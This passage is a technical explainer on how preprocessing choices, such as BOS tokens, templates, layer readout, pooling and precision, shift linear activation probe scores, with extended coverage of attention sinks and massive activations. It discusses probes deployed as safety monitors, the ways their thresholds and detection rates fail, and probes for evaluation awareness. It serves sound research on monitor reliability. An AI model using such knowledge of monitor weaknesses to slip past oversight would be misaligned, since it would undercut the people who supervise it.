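# How special tokens and preprocessing choices change activation probing results

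## How an activation probe is built, and where unstated choices enter

An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful, from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing that text. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the products. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study what the intermediate layers of a neural network contain.

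Companies now run probes on live traffic, mainly because the model already computes the activations and a probe adds only a little arithmetic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a linear probe screens every exchange with the company's Claude models and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The system adds roughly 1% to computation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe as the first of two filters against harmful cyber use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, presents methods that informed the misuse probes now running in Gemini. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe into two common serving programs. Output speed fell by 0.6% in one of them when the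 probe ran on its own graphics processor.

Researchers also use probes for other purposes, such as looking for deception. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) covers probes that predict, while a model is still working on a mathematics problem, whether its solution will be correct. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses probes to look for mistakes in a model's calls to external tools.

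A probe's score depends on the model and the text, but also on how researchers format the text, which activations they keep and how they combine them. Papers often leave these choices out. Noël (2026) tried to rebuild a published probe in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, but the probe's published description did not specify which layers to include, which tokens to drop, whether to truncate long prompts, or how the prompt file marked the end of a line.

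### What the model computes for each token

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or special symbols. The model looks up a vector (a list of up to several thousand numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, also called blocks. Llama-3.1-8B, which is common in probing research, has 32 layers.

Each layer has two sublayers. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network (MLP) then works on each token separately. Neither replaces the token's vector. Each adds its output to it:

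x ← x + attention(norm(x))

x ← x + MLP(norm(x))

The running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is the activation that most probes read.

Attention in these models is causal, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The activation at the last token can therefore reflect the whole text, while the activation at the first token reflects only that token. If every input opens with the same beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, the activation there is identical for every input, apart from rounding, and cannot separate true statements from false ones. Changing the start of the text can affect the activations of all later tokens, but changing the end does not affect earlier ones. The first token also tends to receive a large share of attention regardless of its meaning (an attention sink) and to have extremely large activation values (massive activations).

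The "norm" in the formulas is a rescaling step before each sublayer. The older form, LayerNorm, subtracts the vector's mean, divides by the root mean square of what remains, then multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. With either form, doubling the length of the residual vector barely changes the sublayer's input, but it doubles the weighted sum computed by a linear probe on the raw residual stream.

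### The probe and its threshold

For an activation x with d numbers, a linear probe computes

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

where w is a vector of weights and b a constant. A logistic function can turn s into a probability. The probe's verdict is "yes" if the score lies above a threshold and "no" otherwise.

Logistic regression trains w and b on labelled examples by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that grows when the probe assigns high probability to the wrong label. A simpler method sets w to the difference of means, w = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the average activation of the positive examples and μ₋ that of the negative ones. If true statements average (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1), w is (2, 0), and the probe uses only the first coordinate. This method needs no training, but it doesn't supply the threshold needed to classify an example.

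If a preprocessing choice changes x to x + δ, the formula implies that the score changes by w·δ. A small δ along w can change the classification if the score was close to the threshold, while even a large δ at right angles to w has no effect on the score. When δ is the same for every example, all scores shift by the same amount, so their order doesn't change, but the old threshold may now be wrong.

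### Measuring how well a probe works

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts. For example, a probe with a threshold of zero might score three harmful requests at 2.0, 0.5 and −0.4, and three harmless ones at 1.0, −1.0 and −2.0. Four of its six verdicts are correct, so its accuracy is 67%.

AUROC ignores the threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

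AUROC = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½ P(S₊ = S₋)

In the example, the harmful request has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score harmless requests above harmful ones. Adding 3 to every score leaves AUROC at 0.78 but puts all six requests above the threshold, so accuracy drops to 50%. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), which studies language models that answer questions about another model's activations, reports a similar case. On one yes-or-no task, such an oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.83 because it answered "No" by default, although its relative preference between the two answers still carried a strong signal about which was correct.

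People who run monitors usually care about a third measure, the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. They set the threshold so that, for example, at most 5% of harmless examples trigger an alarm, then measure what share of harmful ones do. A monitor with a high AUROC can still do poorly on this measure. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a monitor for high-stakes requests that combined activations with features of the visible text. Its AUROC was 0.957, but it caught only 64.2% of high-stakes requests at the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per check or per task. Gao calculates that 5% per check becomes 40% per task if a task contains ten independent checks.

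A threshold set on one dataset can also fail on another, as it did in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026). On an independent set of prompts, the paper's probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

### One sentence through the pipeline

Applying a truth probe to the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney." takes nine steps from text file to score, and each step requires a choice.

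1. The raw string. Files differ in how they mark line endings, and scripts differ in whether they trim spaces or cut long texts short.

2. The template. A researcher can submit the bare sentence or wrap it in a chat template, the fixed pattern of role markers that a chat model expects around messages, perhaps with an instruction in front. With the template, the input often ends in tokens that open the assistant's turn, and no longer in the full stop.

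3. The tokenizer. The sentence becomes about seven tokens, or eight with a BOS token. In the software library documented in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the usual default adds the BOS token to any text string. If sentences of different lengths share a batch, the tokenizer also fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens, on the left or on the right.

4. The forward pass. The model runs at some numerical precision and with some number of texts per batch, and both affect rounding.

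5. The layer. Besides picking a depth, one has to pick a side. Alfano and colleagues read the vector that enters a block, while Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, read the vector that leaves it. "Layer 16" can mean either, and the two differ by everything that block adds.

6. The readout position, or pooling. The model produces one activation per token, and the probe has to deliver one score per text. It can read a single token, often the last, or combine several. For a linear probe it makes no difference whether one averages the activations and then scores them or averages the scores, because the weighted sum of an average is the average of the weighted sums. With a maximum in place of the average, that equality fails.

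7. Scaling. Many researchers standardise each activation dimension to mean zero and variance one over the training set. The training means and variances are then part of the probe. Somebody who reuses the weights but recomputes the statistics on new data has a different probe.

8. The probe. The options include logistic regression, a difference of means or a small neural network, and each depends on the examples that define the two classes. For neural-network probes the random starting point matters too. Kramár and colleagues found enough variation between starting points that they trained many probes and kept the best on validation data.

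9. The score. One number has to stand for the result, and it may already contain a selection. Noël follows the practice of earlier studies and reports the largest distance of AUROC from 0.5 over all layers, a statistic that also disregards whether the direction points the right way.

The settings of three studies from 2026 give an idea of the spread:

| | Khatri | Noël | Alfano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
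| Text | short texts without a template | task text with an evaluation or deployment instruction around it | multi-turn agent conversations |
| Layers | after block 3 and at 50%, 75% and 100% of depth | all, with the best one counting | a chosen set, at the entrance of each block |
| Tokens | last prompt token; generated tokens 5, 10 and 20 | average over the prompt without BOS and whitespace tokens | every token, with a running memory of earlier ones |
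| Probe | logistic regression and small neural networks | difference of means | recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters |
| Measure | accuracy and share of verdicts that flip | largest distance of AUROC from 0.5 | detection rate at a threshold that flags at most 5% of benign validation conversations |

### Why a wrong choice goes unnoticed

A mistake at one of these steps rarely raises an error, because the resulting vector still has the expected length. Code that reads the last position returns a vector of the same length whether the token there is a full stop, a role marker or padding, and so does code that averages over tokens, with or without the BOS token.

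Checking the model's output does not always reveal that preprocessing has changed the activations. By default, TransformerLens removes the mean from the weights that write to the residual stream. In a model with LayerNorm, this leaves the predictions unchanged because the normalisation would subtract that mean anyway. But the residual vectors change, so a probe trained on the original vectors receives different inputs. Other failures are easier to notice. When Khatri ran Gemma-3-4B in the 16-bit format float16, values grew too large for the format and most of the stored activations came out as "not a number".

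The probe may also score well despite the mistake. If the same error affects the training and test data, the probe learns to fit it, and the problem shows only when someone else extracts the activations differently. A test set can also be too easy to reveal the mistake. On a standard set of prompts for evaluation awareness (whether a model registers that it is being tested), Noël found that a classifier that saw only which words each prompt contained reached an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also scrambled the labels that gave meaning to the direction of Archit Manek's probe, which had been published for four models. The resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. A good score on such data is therefore weak evidence that the activations were extracted correctly.

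### Three things that can happen

A preprocessing choice may change the activations without changing the probe's classifications. Khatri trained 768 probes, each on either film-review sentiment or spam, and reran the same texts with other batch sizes and precisions. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, a different batch size changed the activations at the last prompt token by around 1% of their length, but only 0.14% of the probes' classifications changed. In 32-bit precision, any differences in the activations were far smaller, and none of the 201,960 classifications changed.

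Individual verdicts may change while the summary figures hardly move. The same bfloat16 disturbance changed the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, after which the two runs' texts diverged. Across all the configurations Khatri compared, 2.76% of verdicts differed by the twentieth generated token, but accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points. The flips nearly cancelled out, with 6,671 going from "no" to "yes" and 6,813 going the other way. Where the generated text had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts flipped, compared with 0.15% where it had stayed the same. These tasks were fairly easy, and Khatri expects safety probes, which work on harder material with strict false-alarm limits, to be more sensitive.

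The third possibility is that the scientific conclusion changes. Noël asked whether larger models show more evaluation awareness, using four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The probe direction was the mean activation on prompts that announce an evaluation minus the mean on prompts that describe ordinary use. With one description of ordinary use, the scores rose with model size (0.170, 0.176, 0.189 and 0.217). With another, they were 0.242, 0.187, 0.186 and 0.188. The correlation with the logarithm of model size went from +0.94 to −0.82, although the models, the task text, the test items and the wording of the evaluation announcement were the same. Four models are few for a correlation, so Noël repeated the analysis on separate halves of the test items for all 36 combinations of wordings. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.78, which is hard to explain if the trends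 were only noise in the items. The trend was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15.

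## Why the first token has extreme activations and draws attention

The first token of a text is usually an attention sink with massive activations, almost regardless of which token it is. This is the main reason several preprocessing choices matter. Adding a BOS token, choosing which tokens to average and choosing where the probe reads all affect whether these extreme values reach the probe.

### Discovery and definitions

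In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues were looking for a more efficient way to run language models on long streams of text. A model caches what it has computed for earlier tokens, and keeping only the most recent part of this cache saves memory. But perplexity, a measure of prediction error, jumped by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens left the cache, as Rizwan, Salam and Uddin recount in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). Keeping just four initial tokens solved the problem. Later tokens attended heavily to these initial tokens even though they carried almost no meaning, a pattern Xiao and colleagues named the attention sink.

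A widely used measure is the sink rate, which Xiangming Gu and colleagues introduced. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, compute it in two steps. For a text with positions 0 to T − 1, let a_ij be the attention weight that token i gives to token j in one attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer. The average attention that token j receives in that head is

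ā_j = (a_jj + … + a_(T−1)j) / (T − j)

and the sink rate of position j is the share of heads, counted over all layers, in which this average exceeds a threshold ε:

sink rate_j = (number of heads with ā_j > ε) / (layers × heads per layer)

The usual ε is 0.3. Kiya and colleagues measured a sink rate of 0.93 for the first token of LLaMA-2-7B, which means that the token received more than 30% of the attention on average in 93% of the model's heads (about 950 of 1,024). The rate also depends on text length, because early tokens have few tokens to attend to. The fourth token, for example, gives 25% of its attention to each visible token if it spreads it evenly. This makes rates from texts of different lengths hard to compare.

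Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, linked sinks to extreme values in the residual stream. In the term "massive activation", the word "activation" means one number and not a token's whole vector. A number x in the hidden state h (all the residual vectors of a text at one layer) counts as massive if

|x| > 100 and |x| ≥ 1,000 × median(|h|)

For a short sentence, the hidden state of LLaMA-2-7B contains about 40,000 numbers, of which at most four are massive. The largest was 2,622, while the median size across all the numbers was 0.2. The massive values always occurred in dimensions 1415 and 2533, appeared abruptly at layer 2 and stayed nearly constant up to layer 30. From layer 3 onwards, attention went mostly to the tokens that had them.

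The cut-off for calling an activation "massive" is a convention. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, trained several versions of a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model. One version met the definition with a largest activation of 235 because its median was only 0.2. Another had a largest activation of 158 but didn't meet the definition because its median was 0.7.

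### Why attention has to go somewhere

An attention head compares the current token's query vector q_i with the key vector k_j of every visible token, and turns the resulting scores into weights with the softmax function:

s_ij = q_i·k_j / √d

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i0) + … + exp(s_ii))

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The head's output is the average of the tokens' value vectors under these weights. The weights are all positive and always add up to one, so a head cannot simply pass over every token. According to a widely discussed explanation, which Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, the weight collects on an uninformative token whenever no visible token is relevant to the head.

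For example, suppose a hundred ordinary tokens each score −5 and the first token scores +1. The first token then gets 80% of the attention weight. If one of the ordinary tokens becomes relevant and scores +4, that token gets 94% and the first token's share falls to about 5%. The sink thus gets most of the weight unless another token is relevant. Similarly, Sun, Chen and colleagues observed that many scores between ordinary tokens were negative, while those for tokens with massive activations were slightly positive.

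Rizwan and colleagues cite a measurement by Zihan Qiu and colleagues (2025) in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention, averaged over the layers of a 15-billion-parameter model, and 83% in one layer.

If the sum-to-one rule contributes to sinks, removing it should weaken them. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between zero and one independently of the others. The sink largely disappeared, but the sigmoid version learned more slowly. They tested this only in models with 152 million parameters.

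The softmax rule does not explain why the first token takes this role. Sun, Chen and colleagues point out that it is the only token that every other token can attend to. But the model can use it as a default only if something in the early layers makes it recognisable, whatever word it is.

### How the first token becomes different

The causal mask lets the token at position zero attend only to itself, so its attention weight a_00 is 1. Each head therefore outputs that token's own value vector, and the attention sublayer reduces to a fixed matrix multiplication. At later positions, each head outputs a weighted average of several value vectors, whose differences partly cancel.

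Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, calculate the size of this effect in a simplified model. They assume that every value vector has length one and makes the same angle with a common axis u:

v_i = c·u + √(1 − c²)·r_i

where c is the cosine of that angle and r_i is a random direction at right angles to u. For attention weights p_i, the expected squared length of the output is

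c² + (1 − c²)·(p_0² + p_1² + …)

At position zero the only weight is one, so the squared length of the output is 1. With equal weights on sixteen tokens and c = 0.5, where c is the length of the part common to all tokens, the squared length is 0.25 + 0.75/16, or about 0.30, so the output is only about 0.54 long. Averaging preserves the common part but shrinks the random parts. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, without a BOS token, Peng and colleagues measured an average length of 0.87 at position zero, 0.73 at position 4 and 0.59 at position 64.

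An MLP in an early layer then turns this modest difference into an extreme one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how this happens in LLaMA-2-7B. Its MLP computes two projections of its input, passes one of them through an activation function, multiplies the two together and projects the result back to the residual stream. For tokens that develop massive activations, the activation function changes its input very little. In a few output dimensions k, the whole calculation then comes close to

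output_k ≈ λ_k (s·h)²

where h is the normalised input, s is a fixed direction and λ_k is a very large number. An ordinary token has almost no component along s, so its output stays small. The first token's unmixed attention output pushes it towards s, and because of the square, ten times the alignment gives a hundred times the output. All the affected dimensions share nearly the same s, which is why they grow together and in nearly fixed proportions.

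Li and colleagues traced the same event to individual weights. Hidden unit 7890 in an early MLP of LLaMA-2-7B has exceptionally large input weights and responds strongly only to the first token. Its output weights are close to zero for most dimensions and large for a few, including dimension 2533, one of the two where Sun, Chen and colleagues had found the massive values.

These values stay in the residual stream because the middle layers add amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Near the end, one or more layers add values of similar size with the opposite sign, which cancel them. In LLaMA-2-7B, the values appear at layer 2 and vanish at layer 31 of 32. In Qwen3-8B, they appear at layer 7 and vanish over the last two layers, 35 and 36. A probe at 50% or 75% of depth, like Khatri's, reads well inside this range in both models.

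The normalisation before each attention sublayer then makes the vector nearly constant. If one or two coordinates dominate, RMSNorm shrinks all the others almost to nothing. For example, the vectors (2000, 1, −1) and (2000, −3, 2) become practically the same. In LLaMA-2-7B, Li and colleagues found that dimension 2533 of the first token had a value of 1.26 after normalisation, while the average size across dimensions was 0.005. The key computed from such a vector hardly depends on the text. Many heads have learned queries that score highly against that key, which makes the first token an attention sink.

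The identity of the first token matters little. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each vocabulary item in turn at position zero in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items developed massive activations there, though they rarely did so at later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data.

### Creating a sink at another position

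If the first token is special because no other token's information mixes into it, a later token that can attend only to itself should also become a sink. Li and colleagues blocked the token at position 10 from seeing earlier tokens in LLaMA-2-7B, and it became a sink. Kiya and colleagues did the same to the sixteenth token in five models. Its sink rate rose from 0.01 to 0.84 in LLaMA-2-7B, from 0.00 to 0.74 in Llama-3.2-3B, from 0.00 to 0.51 in Qwen2-7B and from 0.00 to 0.47 in Pythia-1b, but only from 0.04 to 0.15 in Mistral-7B-v0.3. Massive activations appeared along with the sinks, and were also weaker in Mistral.

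They also tested the models' rotary position embedding (RoPE), which marks a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors. Giving the first token's key the rotation of a random later position did not substantially lower its sink rate in any of the five models. In LLaMA-2-7B, the rate went from 0.931 to 0.927.

In another experiment, Kiya and colleagues did not change the attention weights and instead used texts that repeated a single token. The value vectors are then all identical, so averaging them changes nothing and every position is in effect unmixed. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared at every position. When one different token was inserted near the start, the massive activations subsided at the positions after it. The insertion gave consistent results in three models, but in Mistral and Pythia the results depended on the particular tokens.

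The BOS token can also cause a sink by itself. When Kiya and colleagues swapped it with the sixteenth token in LLaMA-2-7B, the BOS token had a sink rate of 0.76 in its new position, while the ordinary token moved to first position had a rate of 0.92. In Mistral, the same swap reduced the first position's sink rate from 0.98 to 0.17, and the displaced BOS token had a rate of 0.64. Token identity therefore matters much more in Mistral than in the Llama models, which affects what happens when a researcher leaves out the BOS token.

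### Where the explanations disagree

Researchers agree that the causal mask sets the first token apart, but not on which feature of its attention output starts the chain. Peng and colleagues point to its greater length and stable direction. Li and colleagues point to variance: across different inputs, the first token's output varies more in each dimension, because no averaging smooths it. To test this, they took the output o of a later token and pushed it away from the mean output μ:

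o′ = μ + λ(o − μ)

As λ grew, the token turned into a sink, but multiplying o by the same λ did not produce one. This suggests that vector length is not the trigger, and it fits better with the mechanism of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, in which a token must align with a particular direction. Peng and colleagues accept this result, although their derivation still treats the difference in length as the signal that the MLP detects.

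Papers also differ on how many layers are involved. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace massive activations to one layer, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. There, the normalisation weights before the MLP enlarge the first token's vector more than those of other tokens, and the MLP enlarges it much further. Peng and colleagues describe a circuit spanning two layers in Llama models. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the first covers where the values become massive and the second also covers how earlier computations mark the position. The single-layer pattern is not general, however, as Owen and colleagues note that in Phi-2 and OPT the values build up gradually over many layers.

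The most important dispute is whether massive activations cause sinks. Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded in 2024 that they do, and Li and colleagues also treat them as a link in the chain. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the connection by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one part of the design or training at a time:

| Model | Sink rate | Largest value | Perplexity |
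|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function (DynamicTanh) | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Input normalisation only for queries and keys, plus normalised outputs | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| MLPs replaced by more attention layers | 73.9% | 637 | 10.8 |
| Training loss only from positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| Input-dependent gate for each channel | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
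| Fixed gate for each channel | 42.2% | 1,922 | 10.1 |

With DynamicTanh, sinks became more common while the largest value fell by 96%. Training only on distant positions produced values ten times larger and far fewer sinks. In standard models, sinks usually form through massive activations, but they can also form without them. Researchers using probes therefore cannot infer the size of residual vectors from attention maps alone.

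In the last two rows, the sinks nearly vanish when a gate that depends on the current input lets a head reduce its own output. A fixed gate cannot do this, and the sinks remain. This supports the view that a sink serves as a makeshift off-switch for heads. Peng and colleagues nevertheless argue that forming a sink early helps training. In their one-billion-parameter models, a method that forced a sink raised the average benchmark score from 52.3 to 54.6, with a sink rate of 71%. Gated attention also reached 54.6 with a sink rate below 1%, so the sink itself can hardly be what makes a model better.

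### Setting the extreme values to zero or to their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what massive activations do by overwriting them in the layer where they first appear. Setting four massive activations to zero in LLaMA-2-7B raised perplexity to infinity and cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did not hurt performance. Replacing each massive activation with its mean over 100 other texts hardly changed the model's original perplexity and accuracy.

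Owen and colleagues repeated the test on many more models, this time with a BOS token in front of the text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which a model's prediction is undecided, so lower is better. On text from Wikipedia (the WikiText dataset) the results were:

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,976.89 | 5.13 |
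| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,440.82 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

In LLaMA-2-7B, the extreme activations must be present but need not vary with the text, much like a bias term (the constant b in Wx + b). The attention outputs fit this interpretation. When Sun, Chen and colleagues separated the sink tokens' contribution to these outputs from that of all other tokens, the sink tokens added nearly the same vector at every position.

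The bottom rows of the table show that the conclusion doesn't hold for every model. Phi-4 has massive activations by the definition above, yet it works almost as well without them. Zeroing them raised Gemma-3-12B's perplexity only from 5.49 to 5.52, but raised the smaller Gemma-3-4B's from 6.88 to 172. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models depend on these activations. Zeroing tended to do more harm in models where the values rise sharply in the first layers, stay level and fall sharply at the end, but Gemma-7B was an exception.

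The largest activation is also only approximately constant. Over 100 texts, it averaged 2,557 in LLaMA-2-7B, with a standard deviation of 141. This variation is under 6% of the mean, and the intervention shows that next-token prediction does not need it. But the standard deviation is still about 700 times the median activation, so a probe on the raw residual stream could pick up a great deal of variation from this single dimension.

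### Why full stops and newlines can have the same effect

Position zero is not always the only place with extreme values. Sun, Chen and colleagues found three patterns:

- In LLaMA-2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token has massive activations.
- In LLaMA-2-7B, the first full stop or newline has them too.
- In LLaMA-2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they also occur at other punctuation marks and at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

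Owen and colleagues later found exceptions to this scheme. In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B, massive activations also occurred at content words such as "polished" and "cold".

Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose a mechanism for delimiters similar to that of the first token. The embeddings of full stops and newlines point in almost the same direction as the learned weights of the early normalisation layers, so these tokens come out of normalisation unusually large. In many early heads, the delimiter then attends mostly to itself, so its attention output stays nearly unmixed with that of other tokens. The same MLP that amplifies the first token then amplifies this output. This explains why delimiters are affected, but not why only the first one in a text is affected in LLaMA-2-7B. Kiya and colleagues, who forced sinks to form mid-text, leave open whether natural ones have the same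 origin.

A rule such as "drop the first token" can therefore miss some of the extreme vectors. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney.", the full stop is both the first delimiter and the last token, so a truth probe that reads the last token in LLaMA-2-7B reads a vector with massive activations. Its other dimensions may still hold information about the sentence, but normalisation shrinks them to a small fraction of the whole. Noël's average, which leaves out BOS and whitespace tokens, would exclude a newline but keep a full stop. Applying the size criterion to every token at the chosen layer finds such cases in any model.

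### Designs that weaken or move the effect

Much of the research above concerns Llama models and others built like them. Some newer models differ enough that their activations need to be examined separately.

Gemma models normalise the output of each sublayer as well as its input. In Gemma-2-2B and several Gemma-3 models, the largest activations keep growing through the layers. In Gemma-3 they can exceed about 65,500, the largest number float16 can hold, which is consistent with the overflow in Khatri's run.

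Gated attention multiplies each head's output by a factor between zero and one that the model computes from the current token. Rizwan and colleagues report that in an experiment by Qiu and colleagues, such a gate reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. A gate with one factor for all heads also reduced the extreme activations but left the first token with 30.1% of the attention. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a similar result with a single gate per token, which left a sink rate of 31.2%. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit, but their models had only about one million parameters, so their result is weak evidence about large models.

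A learned sink term gives each head a place to put unneeded attention without using a token from the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues added an extra key and value to every head, both learned in training and the same for all inputs. A GPT-2 model trained this way performed as well as the standard one and had no massive activations. Owen and colleagues confirmed that the method reduces massive activations in GPT-2, but it failed in their LLaMA model, where the largest activation was 1,416 without the extra term and 1,512 with it. Attention went to the extra term in layers 3 to 6 and then returned to the BOS token. A model described as having a learned sink term may therefore still have extreme activations at the first token.

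With sliding-window attention, each token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, so later tokens in a long text cannot attend directly to the first one. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work on models that alternate sliding-window and full-attention layers, where only the full-attention layers had a sink at position zero. They suggest that Mistral depends heavily on its BOS token because position zero was often outside the window during training, so the model did not learn to build a sink from position alone. They did not test this by training comparable models with and without a window.

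The largest change comes from hybrid models, which replace most full-attention layers with linear attention. Linear attention has no softmax over tokens and stores information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses 69 linear layers and 24 full-attention layers. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* that the extreme values in such models peak immediately before each full-attention layer. In five architectures with one full-attention layer in twelve, the peak fell there in at least 99.4% of cases. The same pattern appeared in 12 public models from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families, with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters.

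The values drop less between peaks when the full-attention layers are closer together. In a 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet model, they kept on average 18% of their peak size when one layer in twelve used full attention, 27% with one in six and 78% with one in three. When full-attention layers are widely spaced, probes on neighbouring layers may therefore receive activations of very different magnitudes, which does not happen in the middle layers of LLaMA-2-7B. Output gates on the full-attention layers made the peaks much smaller, but the pattern remained, and it also appears in Qwen3.5, which has such gates. When Su, Sun and colleagues deleted the four largest values at the input of every full-attention layer in these models, average benchmark accuracy fell by between 22% and 64% of its normal level.

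## Deciding whether the input starts with a BOS token

Starting the input with a BOS token can change a model's activations and predictions, even though the token carries no information about the text that follows. The effects are fairly small in Llama models. In Mistral-7B, the choice determines which token has the extreme activations, and some Gemma models can hardly predict text without a BOS token.

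### Where the token comes from

The tokenizer, the chat template and the library that runs the model can each add a BOS token to the start of a text, and each has its own default.

Whether a tokenizer adds a BOS token depends on the model family. According to *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026), the Llama-3.2 tokenizer adds one automatically, Pythia has one but its tokenizer does not add it, and Qwen3.5 does not define one. Kiya and colleagues report that the LLaMA-2 and Mistral tokenizers also add a BOS token, while the Qwen2 tokenizer does not. In GPT-2, the BOS token has the same id as the end-of-text token, so the id alone does not show which role the token plays.

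TransformerLens can override the tokenizer's choice of whether to add a BOS token. If the researcher sets the option explicitly, the library follows that setting. Otherwise it uses the model's default, if there is one (for the BLOOM models, the default is to add nothing). In all other cases it adds the token, even for models trained without one. The documentation explains that attention heads often use the first position as a "resting position" and lose information from the token there, and that adding a BOS token seems to give better results in practice.

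The attention sink mechanism makes the first token's vector nearly constant after the early layers. Without a BOS token, the first token of "Paris is the capital of France." is "Paris", so a probe that reads it in a middle layer gets a vector that hardly depends on the word. With a BOS token in front, "Paris" becomes the second token and keeps an ordinary activation.

The library's setting applies to text strings but not to token ids. Pythia receives a BOS token if a researcher passes "The capital of Australia is Sydney." as a string, but not if the researcher first runs Pythia's own tokenizer and passes the ids. Liu used TransformerLens for Pythia-1B but kept each tokenizer's native behaviour, so anyone who repeats the experiment with plain strings has to turn off the library's default.

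### What removal does to the attention sink

Kiya and colleagues measured the first token's sink rate on 100 Wikipedia texts of 64 tokens each. For the two models whose tokenizers add no BOS token, they measured only the condition without it:

| Model | Tokenizer adds BOS | Sink rate with BOS | Sink rate without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | yes | 93.2% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | yes | 98.8% | 92.2% |
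| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | yes | 98.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | no | – | 81.7% |
| Pythia-1b | no | – | 73.4% |

Peng and colleagues found the same contrast on educational web pages. Removing the BOS token reduced the sink rate from 87.45% to 1.87% in Mistral-7B-v0.3, but only from 93.69% to 89.40% in Llama-3.1-8B.

They also showed that the small drop in Llama comes entirely from the first two blocks. Excluding these blocks, the average is 95.39% with a BOS token and 95.35% without one. The published averages imply that, with a BOS token, the first token is a sink in about 37% of the heads in the first block and 99% in the second. Without a BOS token, the rate is close to zero in both. The model can identify the BOS token from its embedding, but it needs two blocks to turn any other first token into a sink.

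Omitting the BOS token can also affect activations in later blocks. It changes how the heads in the first two blocks distribute their attention, and the output of those heads remains in the residual stream, where later layers read it. Equal sink rates in the middle of the model therefore do not show that the activations there are equal. A probe on the first or second block is especially likely to be affected, because the attention pattern itself changes there.

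### Where the massive activations go

When the sink disappears from Mistral's first token, the massive activations move to another token. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, fed Mistral-7B a short text with the BOS token in different places and looked at the output of layer 16:

- Without a BOS token, the massive activations were at the first full stop, and the first token had none.
- With a BOS token at the start, they were at the BOS token, and the full stop lost them.
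- With a BOS token inserted somewhere after the first full stop, both tokens had them.

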